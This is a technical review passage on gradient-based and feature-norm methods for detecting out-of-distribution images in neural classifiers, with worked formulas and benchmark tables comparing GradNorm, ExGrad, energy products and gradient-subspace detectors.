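GradNorm averages the gradients for all labels with equal weight and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm of each label's gradient first and then averages the norms, weighting each label by the probability that the network gives it. For label k, the residual is p with 1 subtracted from its k-th entry. That entry has absolute value 1 − pₖ, and the others add up to 1 − pₖ as well, so the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is 2(1 − pₖ)‖h‖₁. The weighted average is

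ExGrad = 2‖h‖₁ Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

Each term pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability pₖ and 0 otherwise. In the earlier three-class example, with h = (2, 1) and p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), these terms sum to 0.49, so ExGrad is 2 × 3 × 0.49 = 2.94.

Averaging the gradients with these weights before taking the norm would give exactly zero, because it is equivalent to using p as the target. Igoe and colleagues tested this version too and measured an AUROC of 74.1% for the last layer, although a score that is zero for every image should get 50%. The difference presumably comes from rounding errors, which tend to be larger when the features are larger, and it suggests that beating chance on these benchmarks is easy.

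The table shows average AUROCs in percent for four output scores, alone and multiplied by ‖h‖₁. The total variation distance is proportional to GradNorm's V, so multiplying it by ‖h‖₁ gives GradNorm up to a constant. The last row uses Σₖ pₖ², which equals 1 − Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) and so ranks images in the reverse order of ExGrad's output factor.

| Output score | Small data, alone | Small data, times ‖h‖₁ | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times ‖h‖₁ |
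|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Total variation | 93.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| Σₖ pₖ² | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On the small datasets, every output score did better without the feature norm. The total variation distance alone beat GradNorm on five of the six pairs, all except CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and the distance 94.8%. ExGrad averaged 92.5%, better than GradNorm but slightly worse than its own output factor. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between pairs, so the exact ranking means little. But none of the gradient scores had a higher average than a simple function of p.

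The pair with SVHN as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set also shows that the feature norm can make detection worse. Multiplying the total variation distance by ‖h‖₁ lowered the AUROC from 81.1% to 73.5%. The same factor raised the AUROC of ExGrad, which treats large features as a sign of OOD data, from 81.3% to 84.0%. In this network, the MNIST digits apparently had larger features than the SVHN house numbers.

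### ImageNet and the energy product

For ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues built on Huang and colleagues' code and used the same network and OOD sets. Multiplying by the feature norm improved MSP, energy and total variation. The product with energy did best, with an average AUROC of 87.9% compared with GradNorm's 86.4%. It beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by margins ranging from 0.6 points on Textures to 2.3 on Places. Combining features with outputs clearly helped on this network, but GradNorm's combination, which comes from differentiating the KL divergence, was not the best one.

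Adding the same constant to every entry of the bias b leaves GradNorm unchanged but changes how ‖h‖₁ times energy ranks images, because the constant shifts the score more for images with large features. This is a weakness of the energy product because cross-entropy training does not fix the constant, so the product's success depends partly on the offset of a particular network's logits.

Igoe and colleagues then varied the norm of h, trying 12 norms with each of the four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations, the L0.3 norm times energy, reached 91.7%. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the norm on the test data. The 91.7% shows what a product of this form could reach on these four OOD sets, but the same formula might do worse on others.

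### Why ExGrad fails on ImageNet

ExGrad's AUROC on ImageNet averaged only 69.4%, most likely because its two factors conflict. Confident predictions on ID images make Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) small, while the features of those images tend to be large. The predicted-class version of GradNorm has the same conflict. The output factor alone separates ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 79.9%, so multiplying it by ‖h‖₁ lowered the AUROC by 10.5 points. For total variation, where both factors are high for ID images, the same multiplication raised the AUROC by 4.8 points.

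Igoe and colleagues give only part of this explanation. They note that ExGrad's output factor moves in the opposite direction to the feature norm, but they say it is unclear why ExGrad does poorly on ImageNet, and they suspect the large increase in the number of classes.

Opposed factors cannot explain the other weak result, 74.8% for ‖h‖₁ Σₖ pₖ², because both factors should be high for ID images. On each of the four OOD sets, this product scored within half a point of Huang and colleagues' earlier result for ‖h‖₁ alone, so the output factor evidently had almost no effect on the ranking. That is surprising, since Σₖ pₖ² is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 0.2 when it splits it evenly among five.

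One possible cause of the poor result is that the calculation averaged pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the 1,000 classes instead of summing it. One minus that average lies between 0.999 and 1 for every image. Used alone, it would still rank images in the same order as Σₖ pₖ², but as a multiplier it would have almost no effect. If so, the result is weak evidence about how well Σₖ pₖ² works as an output score.

### Why familiar images often have larger features

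GradNorm and the forward-only products rely on ID images having larger features than OOD images. A common explanation, given in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), is that cross-entropy forces the feature vector h to be large during training. Logits are dot products between h and the class weights, so once an image is on the right side of the decision boundary, lengthening h increases the confidence and lowers the loss. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this explanation is not general. When they trained a network with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the overall feature norm fell during training but the gap between ID and OOD images remained.

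Park and colleagues explain the norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier. For the last hidden layer, this classifier replaces each last-layer weight with its sign, +1 or −1. Its logit for a class is the sum of the activations with positive weights minus the sum of those with negative weights. Training on an image of a class tends to switch on the units with positive weights for that class and switch off the others. If only units with positive weights are active, nothing is subtracted, and the largest hidden logit equals ‖h‖₁. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for earlier layers of a simple fully connected network, and rely on existing theory that OOD inputs get lower classifier confidence under certain conditions.

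The equality depends on the match between active units and positive weights, which training enforces only on ID data. Suppose the weight signs are (+, +, −) for class A and (−, −, +) for class B. An ID image with activations (2, 1, 0) has a hidden logit of 3 for class A and a norm of 3. An OOD image with activations (1, 1, 2) has a hidden logit of 0 for both classes but a norm of 4. The hidden classifier favors neither class for the OOD image, as expected under the theory, yet that image has the larger norm.

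Park and colleagues also tested which kind of training produces the gap. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several labelling schemes, including the real classes, random binary labels, a separate label for each image and a single label for all images. The norm separated OOD images from the training images whenever the network had to tell some images apart, even with random labels, but not when all images had the same label. It separated OOD images from new ID images only when the training images that shared a label were also related in content. The gap therefore requires the network to learn something that generalises, but the labels need not be a particular set of classes.

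Another line of work starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Each class's features cluster around their mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, and the last-layer weights align with those means. An image that partly resembles two classes could then have a feature vector between their means, and the midpoint of two such means is shorter than either. *BootOOD* (2025) uses the consistent length of ID features to train a detector that separates ID from OOD data by length alone.

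However, neural collapse does not imply that length is the best signal. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes NeCo, a detector that assumes OOD features lie mostly outside the subspace that ID features occupy. NeCo measures the part of h inside that subspace and divides it by the length of h, which removes the overall norm. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the Neural Collapse Inspired detector, which measures how well the centred feature vector aligns with the weights of the predicted class and adds a term for the norm. Like GradNorm, it combines the size of the features with evidence about the class.

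### When the feature norm is misleading

Park and colleagues' own results show that the plain norm can be unreliable. Its average AUROC was 92.40% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.99% on ImageNet, where the network was a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Its FPR95 on ImageNet was 95.22%, about what an uninformative score would get. The norm had done considerably better on Huang and colleagues' ImageNet network.

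Park and colleagues divided ‖h‖₁ by the number of active units, reasoning that an ID image also switches many units off. This negative-aware norm (NAN) raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 57.99% to 92.32%, compared with 90.42% for energy on the same network. It was also less sensitive than the plain norm to the width of the last hidden layer. GradNorm may do worse on wide networks for a related reason, since the plain norm is one of its factors.

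For a given ‖h‖₁, NAN is higher when the activation is spread over fewer units, while the L0.3 norm from Igoe and colleagues' search is higher when it is spread over more. Each worked well on a different ImageNet network, though only the L0.3 norm was chosen using test data. The activation pattern that distinguishes familiar images may therefore differ between networks.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that ID images generally have larger feature norms than OOD images. They attribute Park and colleagues' observation mostly to simple networks and very long training, and show public ImageNet models in which OOD norms can be larger. They also found that the typical norm differs strongly between classes, so a score that multiplies by the norm penalises ID images from classes with small norms, much as raw energy penalises classes with small logits.

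Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis score. Across 44 ImageNet models, this improved the score on 41 and lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. They found that the unscaled score tended to treat images with small feature norms as ID, even though many OOD images had small norms. Removing the norm helped because the score was using it in the wrong direction, so the improvement does not show that the norm carries no information.

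Their comparison also shows that the energy product from Igoe and colleagues is not a safe default. Energy had an FPR95 of 95.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50, which is no better than chance at that threshold, and 47.3% on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The architecture was the same, so differences in training probably account for much of the gap.

Other studies find the same dependence on training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) groups GradNorm with energy and the maximum logit as scores sensitive to the size of the features. On a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, energy averaged 94.53% AUROC and MSP 93.41%. When the network was trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, energy fell to 83.48% and MSP to 87.82%. *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection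 in Long-Tail Learning* (2024) compared three training methods and found a clear gap in norms between CIFAR-10 and SVHN only for the one designed to enlarge ID norms.

*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) later applied NAN to an object detection model that has to find both known and unknown objects. NAN responded more strongly to unknown objects than the model's confidence did, but it also gave high values to edges and small fragments of background. Confidence suppressed the background well but missed unknown objects, so the paper combines the two. In this setting, a large norm seems to indicate that a region contains visual structure, whether or not the model knows the object.

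### What the critique leaves open

Igoe and colleagues allow that gradients may contain useful information for OOD detection, but they do not believe that existing gradient scores extract anything that simpler calculations cannot. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) summarises their position as the claim that layer representations can recover most of the information. Representations can recover all of it for the last layer, but the evidence for earlier layers is experimental and covers only a few scores.

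The most direct reply comes from Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They accept that gradient scores often fail to beat simple measures of the output, but argue that those measures mainly capture ambiguity in the image, while gradients can capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge. To support ExGrad theoretically, they show that when the weights undergo a small random change, the expected KL divergence between the predictions before and after is at most ExGrad times a constant that is the same for every image.

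This bound is weak support for ExGrad as a detector. An upper limit on a quantity need not rank images in the same order as the quantity itself. The bound is also loose for small changes in the weights. Because the probability-weighted average of the label gradients is zero, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to it.

Wang and Ji also propose a new score, Σₖ √pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂², which gives less likely labels more weight than ExGrad does. In the last layer, this score is still the product of ‖h‖₂² and a function of p, so the new label weights add no information beyond h and p. Wang and Ji also weight the gradients of different layers separately, emphasizing deeper ones, and average gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. These two changes do add information that h and p from a single forward pass do not determine.

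Igoe and colleagues also measure only the size of gradients, not whether the gradient of a new image points in the same direction as the gradients of training images. In the last layer, that direction depends only on the directions of h and r, so a forward pass is enough to compute it, but it could still be a more useful summary than the norm. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the activations entering each layer, so two images with the same h can have gradients that differ in both size and direction.

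## Gradients from the whole network

The last layer's gradient is the outer product of the feature vector and the residual, and the gradient of every other fully connected layer has the same form. Let a be the activations that enter a layer and V its weight matrix, so that the layer computes z = Vᵀa. Then

∂L/∂V = a eᵀ,

where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. This derivative is the error signal that backpropagation sends down from the layers above. In the last layer, a is h and e is the residual r.

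### Activations and error signals

Suppose the layer below the features in the earlier three-class example has three inputs and computes h₁ = a₁ + a₃ and h₂ = a₂ + a₃. One image produces the inputs (2, 1, 0) and another produces (1, 0, 1). Both give h = (2, 1), so they have the same logits and the same last-layer gradient, and no score computed from h can separate them. The error signal for this layer is (−0.335, 0.245) for both images, with absolute values that add up to 0.58. The inputs add up to 3 for the first image and 2 for the second, so the L1 norm of the layer's gradient is 3 × 0.58 = 1.74 for the first and 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 for the second.

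In this example the difference comes entirely from a, which the forward pass already provides. The error signal adds the sensitivity of the loss to each unit, meaning how much the loss would change if the unit's value changed slightly. A unit can be strongly active but have no effect on later layers, and the layer's own activations do not reveal this. Backpropagation computes these sensitivities by multiplying the next layer's error signal by the connecting weights and, in a network with ReLU units, setting the entries of inactive units to zero. The error signal therefore depends on the residual, the later weights and the pattern of active units in later layers.

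The squared L2 norm of the layer's gradient is ‖a‖₂² ‖e‖₂². Ordinary training code returns only the sum of the gradients over a batch, so a detector that needs one norm per image would have to process images one at a time. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) avoids this by computing each image's norm directly from the activations and error signals.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image. Its gradient is a sum of outer products aₛeₛᵀ, one for each position s, as Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, show in matrix form. The squared L2 norm is then

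Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(eₛ · eₜ).

The terms with different s and t compare two image patches and are positive when similar patches receive similar error signals. Contributions from different positions can therefore reinforce or cancel each other, and the norm no longer splits into one activation norm and one error norm.

### What the input already determines

With the weights fixed, the activations entering a layer of a plain feedforward network determine all later activations, and so also the logits, the residual and the error signal propagated back to the layer. The layer's gradient is therefore a function of the activations entering it. In a ResNet, the gradient also depends on the activations that bypass the layer through a shortcut connection. By the data processing inequality, the gradient cannot contain more information about whether an image is OOD than these activations do. The whole-network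 gradient is a function of the pixels, so it cannot contain more of this information than they do.

This limit matters less than it may seem for practical detectors, because a simple score can extract very little from raw pixels. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures information by how well a restricted family of predictors can use one variable to predict another. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption makes the information usable, although it adds none in the classical sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same idea to features, noting that it is easier to learn from embeddings than from short word sequences.

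The norm of a layer's activations does not reflect which units affect the output, because that depends on the weights in later layers. A backward pass uses those weights, so the gradient norm may separate ID from OOD images where a threshold on the activation norm fails. But a more flexible detector could learn the same distinction from the activations, so any advantage for gradients would depend on the detector as well as the data.

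### The hypothesis of larger changes

Lee and AlRegib proposed a reason to expect such an advantage. A trained network has already learned features that suit familiar images, so it should need little change to represent another familiar image. Representing an unfamiliar image should require larger changes to the network and produce larger gradients. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis, because most layers of a deep network extract features.

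Lee and AlRegib extend the idea to their confounding label, which never occurs in training. They imagine a classifier for dogs and horses that receives the label "car". The network only has to connect existing features to the new label if the image is familiar, but it also has to learn new features if the image is unfamiliar, so the total change should be larger.

Lee and colleagues (2023) use the term "purview" for the additional capacity a network would need to represent an input properly. Suppose one network learns only the digits 0 and 6, while another also learns 7. The first learns features for curves and three-way intersections, and the second also learns features for straight lines and corners. When both receive a 1, the second can represent it with a straight line, but the first has to approximate it with curves, so the first network's gradient should be larger.

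However, a large gradient does not necessarily mean that the weights must change a lot to fit the image. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, not the distance to weights that would fit the image. If the loss along one direction is ½k(θ − θ*)², the gradient is k(θ − θ*). A distance of 1 with k = 10 then gives a gradient of 10, while a distance of 5 with k = 1 gives a gradient of 5. Lee and AlRegib interpret the norm as the distance between the weights before and after an update, which is only the length of a single step.

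The formal argument for purview also depends on strong assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that learned features are orthogonal and that the network combines them linearly, and they conclude that the gradient lies in the span of the missing features. But the outer product confines a layer's update to the span of the activations entering it, a property that Behpour and colleagues use in their method. If no unit below responds to straight lines, updating this layer cannot introduce them. The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on experimental evidence.

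### A classifier that reads the size of every layer's gradient

Lee and AlRegib's method uses the label that marks all classes as present to compute one squared L2 gradient norm for each set of weights or biases. A small neural network with two fully connected layers takes these norms as input and learns to tell ID images from OOD images. In the 2023 version, the small network's hidden layer has 40 units.

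To compare gradients with activations, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They recorded gradient norms, activation norms and losses for the MNIST test set and for five sets of colour images, including SVHN and CIFAR-10. In the convolutional layers they examined, MNIST had clearly smaller gradient norms than the other datasets. The losses overlapped, as did the activation norms throughout the network. Since activation norms alone did not separate the datasets, the difference in gradient norms must have come from the error signals or from how those signals combined with the activations across positions.

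In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues made the same comparison on a CIFAR-10 network using adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. Again, gradient norms differed more than activation norms between the original and altered images.

These comparisons favour gradients over one summary of activations, the norm. They do not include detectors that use directions or distances, such as the Mahalanobis score. The 2023 plots show averages for each class, which are easier to separate than individual images. Digits on a plain background are also easy to tell from colour photographs by many other methods.

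Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the gap in gradient norms shrank as the training data became more complex. They take this as evidence that a network trained on richer data has less to learn about other images. But their ImageNet model classified only 32.06% of its test images correctly, compared with 98.24% for the MNIST model. A network that has not learned its own classes well may have large gradients on ID images too, which would also narrow the gap.

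### Detection results and the training examples behind them

The table shows some of the 2023 ResNet-18 results as AUROCs in percent. "Corrected" marks versions of the resized datasets that avoid image artefacts from the original resizing.

| ID set | OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Energy | Layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 91.90 | 95.05 | 98.85 | 99.74 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 81.28 | 95.45 | 97.61 | 99.39 |
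| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.51 | 97.10 | 95.72 | 99.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 92.09 | 99.86 | 92.39 | 99.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, corrected | 89.92 | 91.70 | 87.94 | 92.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 91.50 | 99.68 | 84.95 | 96.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, corrected | 89.60 | 92.59 | 86.41 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.71 | 89.52 | 83.28 | 85.78 |

Layer gradients beat every activation-based detector in 17 of 24 comparisons across two architectures. Six of the seven losses came from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 or one of the ImageNet sets, the test sets with images most like CIFAR-10, and the seventh was a near tie. Both layer gradients and the Mahalanobis score did much worse on the corrected sets, which suggests that they had partly detected resizing artefacts.

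The classifier had a large advantage because Lee and colleagues trained it on images from the OOD set under test. They used cross-validation, so the test images were new, but the classifier had already seen the same kind of shift. MSP and energy use no OOD examples, yet MSP did better than layer gradients on CIFAR-100 and the corrected ImageNet set. The layer norms apparently contained too little information for the small classifier to detect these near-OOD images well.

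In an experiment with adversarial images, the classifier was trained on one type of attack and still reached AUROCs above 90% on five others. On images with inverted colours it reached only 60.50%, compared with 90.15% when its training data included such images.

In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the classifier learned from random noise instead, and GradNorm's average FPR95 was 15.45 points lower than the classifier's. This test is fairer to GradNorm, but noise is a poor substitute for photographs of unfamiliar objects, because a classifier can learn to recognise noise without learning anything useful about a new species of plant. The two sets of results show that the method depends strongly on its training examples, but they don't establish how much information the layer norms contain.

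Lee and colleagues also tested covariate shift. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Layer gradients detected the corrupted images more accurately than the Mahalanobis score in all 95 cases. On a dataset of traffic signs, 37 of 60 differences were statistically significant, and 30 of those favoured gradients. Here too, the classifier learned from examples of both clean and corrupted images. It identified even the mildest brightness changes with 98.48% accuracy. This may be more sensitive than a deployed system needs, because the network may well classify a slightly brighter image correctly.

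### Larger or smaller gradients on OOD images

Lee and AlRegib expect larger gradients on OOD images, while GradNorm relies on smaller ones. Igoe and colleagues point out this conflict but write that both methods use the same loss, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Whether the losses are the same depends on how Lee and AlRegib turn logits into probabilities.

When the label marks every class as present, Lee and AlRegib's formula reduces to the average of log ŷᵢ over the classes, where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. If the ŷᵢ are softmax probabilities, this is GradNorm's loss apart from its sign and a constant, and the gradient norm is identical. But Lee and AlRegib describe the loss as binary cross-entropy between the logits and the label, which normally applies a separate sigmoid to each logit. In that case, the claim that the two losses are identical is wrong.

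The two versions differ in their residuals. Suppose there are ten classes, and a confident prediction has one logit at 9 and the rest at −1, while an undecided one has all ten at 0. GradNorm's residual has an L1 norm of about 1.8 for the confident prediction and zero for the undecided one. The sigmoid version gives 0.66 and 0.50. If the undecided logits were all −3 instead, GradNorm's residual would still be zero, but the sigmoid version would rise to 0.95, above the confident prediction. For the sigmoid loss, the formula alone does not determine which kind of image has the larger last-layer gradient, because that depends on the overall level of the logits.

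Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm's loss produced larger gradients on ID images throughout their ImageNet network. They treated a large norm as a sign of ID data, and the AUROC was well above 50% in each of the network's four blocks. Unfamiliar images therefore do not produce larger gradients under every loss. GradNorm's loss has a uniform target, so the gradient is large when the network has learned its task and makes a confident prediction on an ID image.

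Wang and Ji offer a proof that gradients vanish near familiar inputs when the weights are optimal there, and they treat every gradient norm as a measure of uncertainty, with larger values indicating OOD data. GradNorm is meant to be read in the opposite direction, which mostly explains its poor results in their comparison. They list its AUROC as 10.73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of x into 100% − x, so the intended direction would give 89.27%, slightly above the 88.87% they report for ExGrad. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, reversing the score gives 89.33%, higher than the 88.06% of their full method.

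The direction can also change between networks. When Lee and colleagues tested GradNorm with SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it reached 97.99% on a ResNet but 37.76% on a DenseNet. The lower result means that OOD images tended to have larger gradients on the DenseNet, even though the loss and the datasets were the same. Lee and AlRegib's classifier avoids the problem by learning the direction from examples, so its success does not confirm the direction the hypothesis predicts.

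### Whether deeper gradients help

If unfamiliar images require new features, gradients from the layers that extract features should help detect those images. Huang and colleagues tested this by computing GradNorm from different parts of their ImageNet network. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets, in percent.

| Parameters | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 86.31 | 54.70 |
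| Block 4 (nearest the output) | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 76.41 | 73.52 |
| All parameters | 81.14 | 69.35 |

The last layer did best, and the score from all parameters did considerably worse, even though it includes the last layer. An L1 norm over all parameters is the sum of the layers' norms, so the layers whose norms vary most between images have the most influence on the ranking, whether or not that variation is related to OOD data. The result shows that summing the norms is a poor way to combine the layers, but another combination might still improve on the last layer alone.

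Other scores show smaller differences between the last layer and the whole network. Igoe and colleagues computed seven gradient scores both ways on their six pairs of small datasets. The last layer had the higher average AUROC for four scores, and the whole network for the other three, including ExGrad (92.6% compared with 92.5%). Using all layers raised the average AUROC by at most 1.1 points and lowered it by up to 2.5. Behpour and colleagues averaged their score, which depends on the gradient's direction, over all layers. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this average had an FPR95 of 20.35%, compared with 18.57% for the last layer alone. The last layer also had the lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.82 and 1.49 points.

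Wang and Ji found that including earlier layers helped somewhat. Their method multiplies the gradient norm of layer l by exp(λl), so a larger λ puts more weight on later layers. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.22% with equal weights, 88.21% with only the last layer, and 90.80% at λ = 0.35. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, adding the depth weights raised the AUROC from 81.43% to 87.32%. It seems better to give later layers more weight, as Huang and colleagues' results also suggest.

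Igoe and colleagues also designed a more direct test of the hypothesis. They object that a gradient for a single image only shows how to change the output for that image. The network could fit the new label there without learning anything about images in general. Their BatchGrad score therefore adds one training image from each class, with its correct label:

BatchGrad = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ(x) + Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)‖₁,

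where x is the test image and the xᵢ are the training images with labels yᵢ. To fit all of these at once, the network would have to learn the new image while preserving what it knows. If gradients reveal missing features, the whole-network version should do better than the last-layer version. It did worse, with an average AUROC of 78.7% compared with 92.5%, and Igoe and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis does not explain why gradient detectors work.

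The averages overstate the evidence, because the entire gap comes from one network. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the six pairs.

| ID set | OOD set | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2 | 92.1 |

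Without the two CIFAR-10 rows, the whole network averages 92.9% and the last layer 92.8%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network version performed at chance, although ExGrad, which leaves out the training images, reached about 92% with gradients from all layers.

The formula itself may be the cause. If, for some weight, the training images' gradient is larger in absolute value than the test image's gradient for every label, the test image cannot change the sign of the sum. The absolute value of the sum is then a linear function of the test gradient, and averaging over the labels with probabilities pₖ cancels that gradient because Σₖ pₖ ∇ log pₖ = 0. If this happened for nearly all weights, the score would hardly depend on the test image and the AUROC would be close to 50%. Igoe and colleagues do not report the gradient sizes needed to check this. The last-layer results barely differ from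 ExGrad's, so the training images' gradient would have to be larger than the test image's in the earlier layers but not in the last one.

BatchGrad is thus weaker evidence against the hypothesis than its average suggests, but its results on the other four pairs don't support the hypothesis either. The BatchGrad and GradNorm results together count against the specific prediction that the total size of the required change across the feature-extracting layers is a better signal than its size in the last layer. Lee and AlRegib's trained classifier uses a richer summary, since it can learn to treat a large norm in one layer differently from a large norm in another. Lee and colleagues varied the classifier's labels and architecture but did not test it with the last layer's norms alone, so their results do not show how much the earlier layers contributed. Even a full list of layer norms discards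 most of the gradient, because two images can have equal norms in every layer while their gradients change entirely different weights.

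## The direction of the gradient

Suppose a network has only three weights. Image A has the gradient (6, 3, 2) and image B has (2, 3, 6). The two gradients contain the same numbers in a different order, so every Lp norm is the same for both (the L1 norm is 11, the L2 norm is 7 and the L∞ norm is 6). But fitting A would mainly change the first weight, while fitting B would mainly change the third. If ID images rarely require changes to the third weight, B is the unusual image, and a detector could identify it from the direction of its gradient but not from the norm.

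Comparing gradient directions is harder with millions of weights. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.0002 for the 25 million weights of ResNet-50. Unrelated gradients are therefore almost perpendicular and about equally far apart, which Wu and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using whole gradients. Direction helps only if ID gradients share some structure. The detectors in this section assume that ID gradients lie mostly in a gradient subspace, spanned by a few directions that account for most of their variation, and that OOD gradients lie partly outside it.

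### From a subspace to a score

In the example, let the gradient subspace be the plane of the first two weights. Projecting a gradient onto this plane sets its third entry to zero. A's gradient becomes (6, 3, 0), with a length of 6.71, and B's becomes (2, 3, 0), with a length of 3.61. Dividing each by the original length of 7 gives 0.96 for A and 0.52 for B. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the plane. A detector can use it as a score, and with a threshold of 0.8 it would accept A and reject B.

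The reconstruction error is the length of the dropped part divided by the full length, which is 2/7 = 0.29 for A and 6/7 = 0.86 for B. The squares of the share and the error add up to one, so ranking images by either one gives the same result.

The projected length depends on both the direction and the size of the gradient, so a detector that uses it mixes the two, whereas the share depends only on direction. If B's gradient doubled to (4, 6, 12), its share would still be 0.52, but its projected length would rise to 7.21, above A's 6.71.

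Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find the subspace. It subtracts the mean from the ID gradients and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

### Reducing the gradient to a few hundred numbers

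Wu and colleagues compress the whole-network gradient of the energy and then pass it to an ordinary detector. For a confident prediction, this gradient is close to minus the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so images with the same prediction have gradients that come mostly from the same logit. In the last layer, the gradient is −h pᵀ, and nearly all of its magnitude is in the predicted class's column, so two images with different confident predictions have almost perpendicular gradients there, whatever their features are.

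The next step is to subtract the mean training gradient and divide each entry by its typical size on training data. This division is a diagonal form of Fisher weighting. Without it, the few weights with the largest gradients would dominate the subspace. Wu and colleagues left out the division on two of the four CIFAR-10 networks because it produced many infinite values.

PCA is then difficult because of the amount of data. A ResNet-18 has 11.17 million weights, so the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 560 billion numbers, and their covariance matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. Power iteration avoids storing either the gradients or the matrix. It starts with 200 random directions and computes the inner product of every training gradient with each of them. It then uses these inner products as weights to sum the training gradients into 200 new directions,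 makes these perpendicular to each other, and repeats. Each round amplifies the directions in which the gradients vary most. Automatic differentiation can compute both the inner products and the weighted sums batch by batch, but the procedure still took 14 hours.

Defining the subspace by the mean gradient of each class takes less computation. This approach relies on images of the same class having similar gradients. On test images, the average cosine between an image's gradient and the mean gradient of its class was 0.47 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for ImageNet, far higher than expected for unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues use class means for all their ImageNet networks and for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

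The reduced gradient consists of the inner products of a test gradient with the chosen directions, and has 200 entries for most CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 for ImageNet. Distance-based detectors such as KNN and the Mahalanobis score can use it directly in place of h. MSP and energy are computed from logits, so Wu and colleagues train a small linear classifier on the reduced gradients of labelled training images and compute the scores from its outputs. On ImageNet, this classifier reached an accuracy of 74.24%, close to the 76.13% of the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients. The reduced gradient evidently retains the class, which is partly expected because the energy gradient contains p and so already depends on the original prediction.

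ReAct needed a further change because clipping all the entries made detection worse. Wu and colleagues found that OOD gradients had ordinary values in the leading entries (roughly as many entries as there are classes) and unusually large values in the later ones. They therefore clip only the later entries, which on ImageNet are the last 50 of 1,000. This makes sense for a PCA subspace, where later entries belong to directions with little ID variation. But in a class-mean subspace, as they define it, the entries follow the order of the classes, so the last 50 entries just correspond to the last 50 classes.

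### Evidence that the subspace exists

To test the assumption, Wu and colleagues measured reconstruction errors for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 1,000 images from each set.

| Subspace | Directions | Training images | ID test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 10 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| PCA | 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| PCA | 200 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

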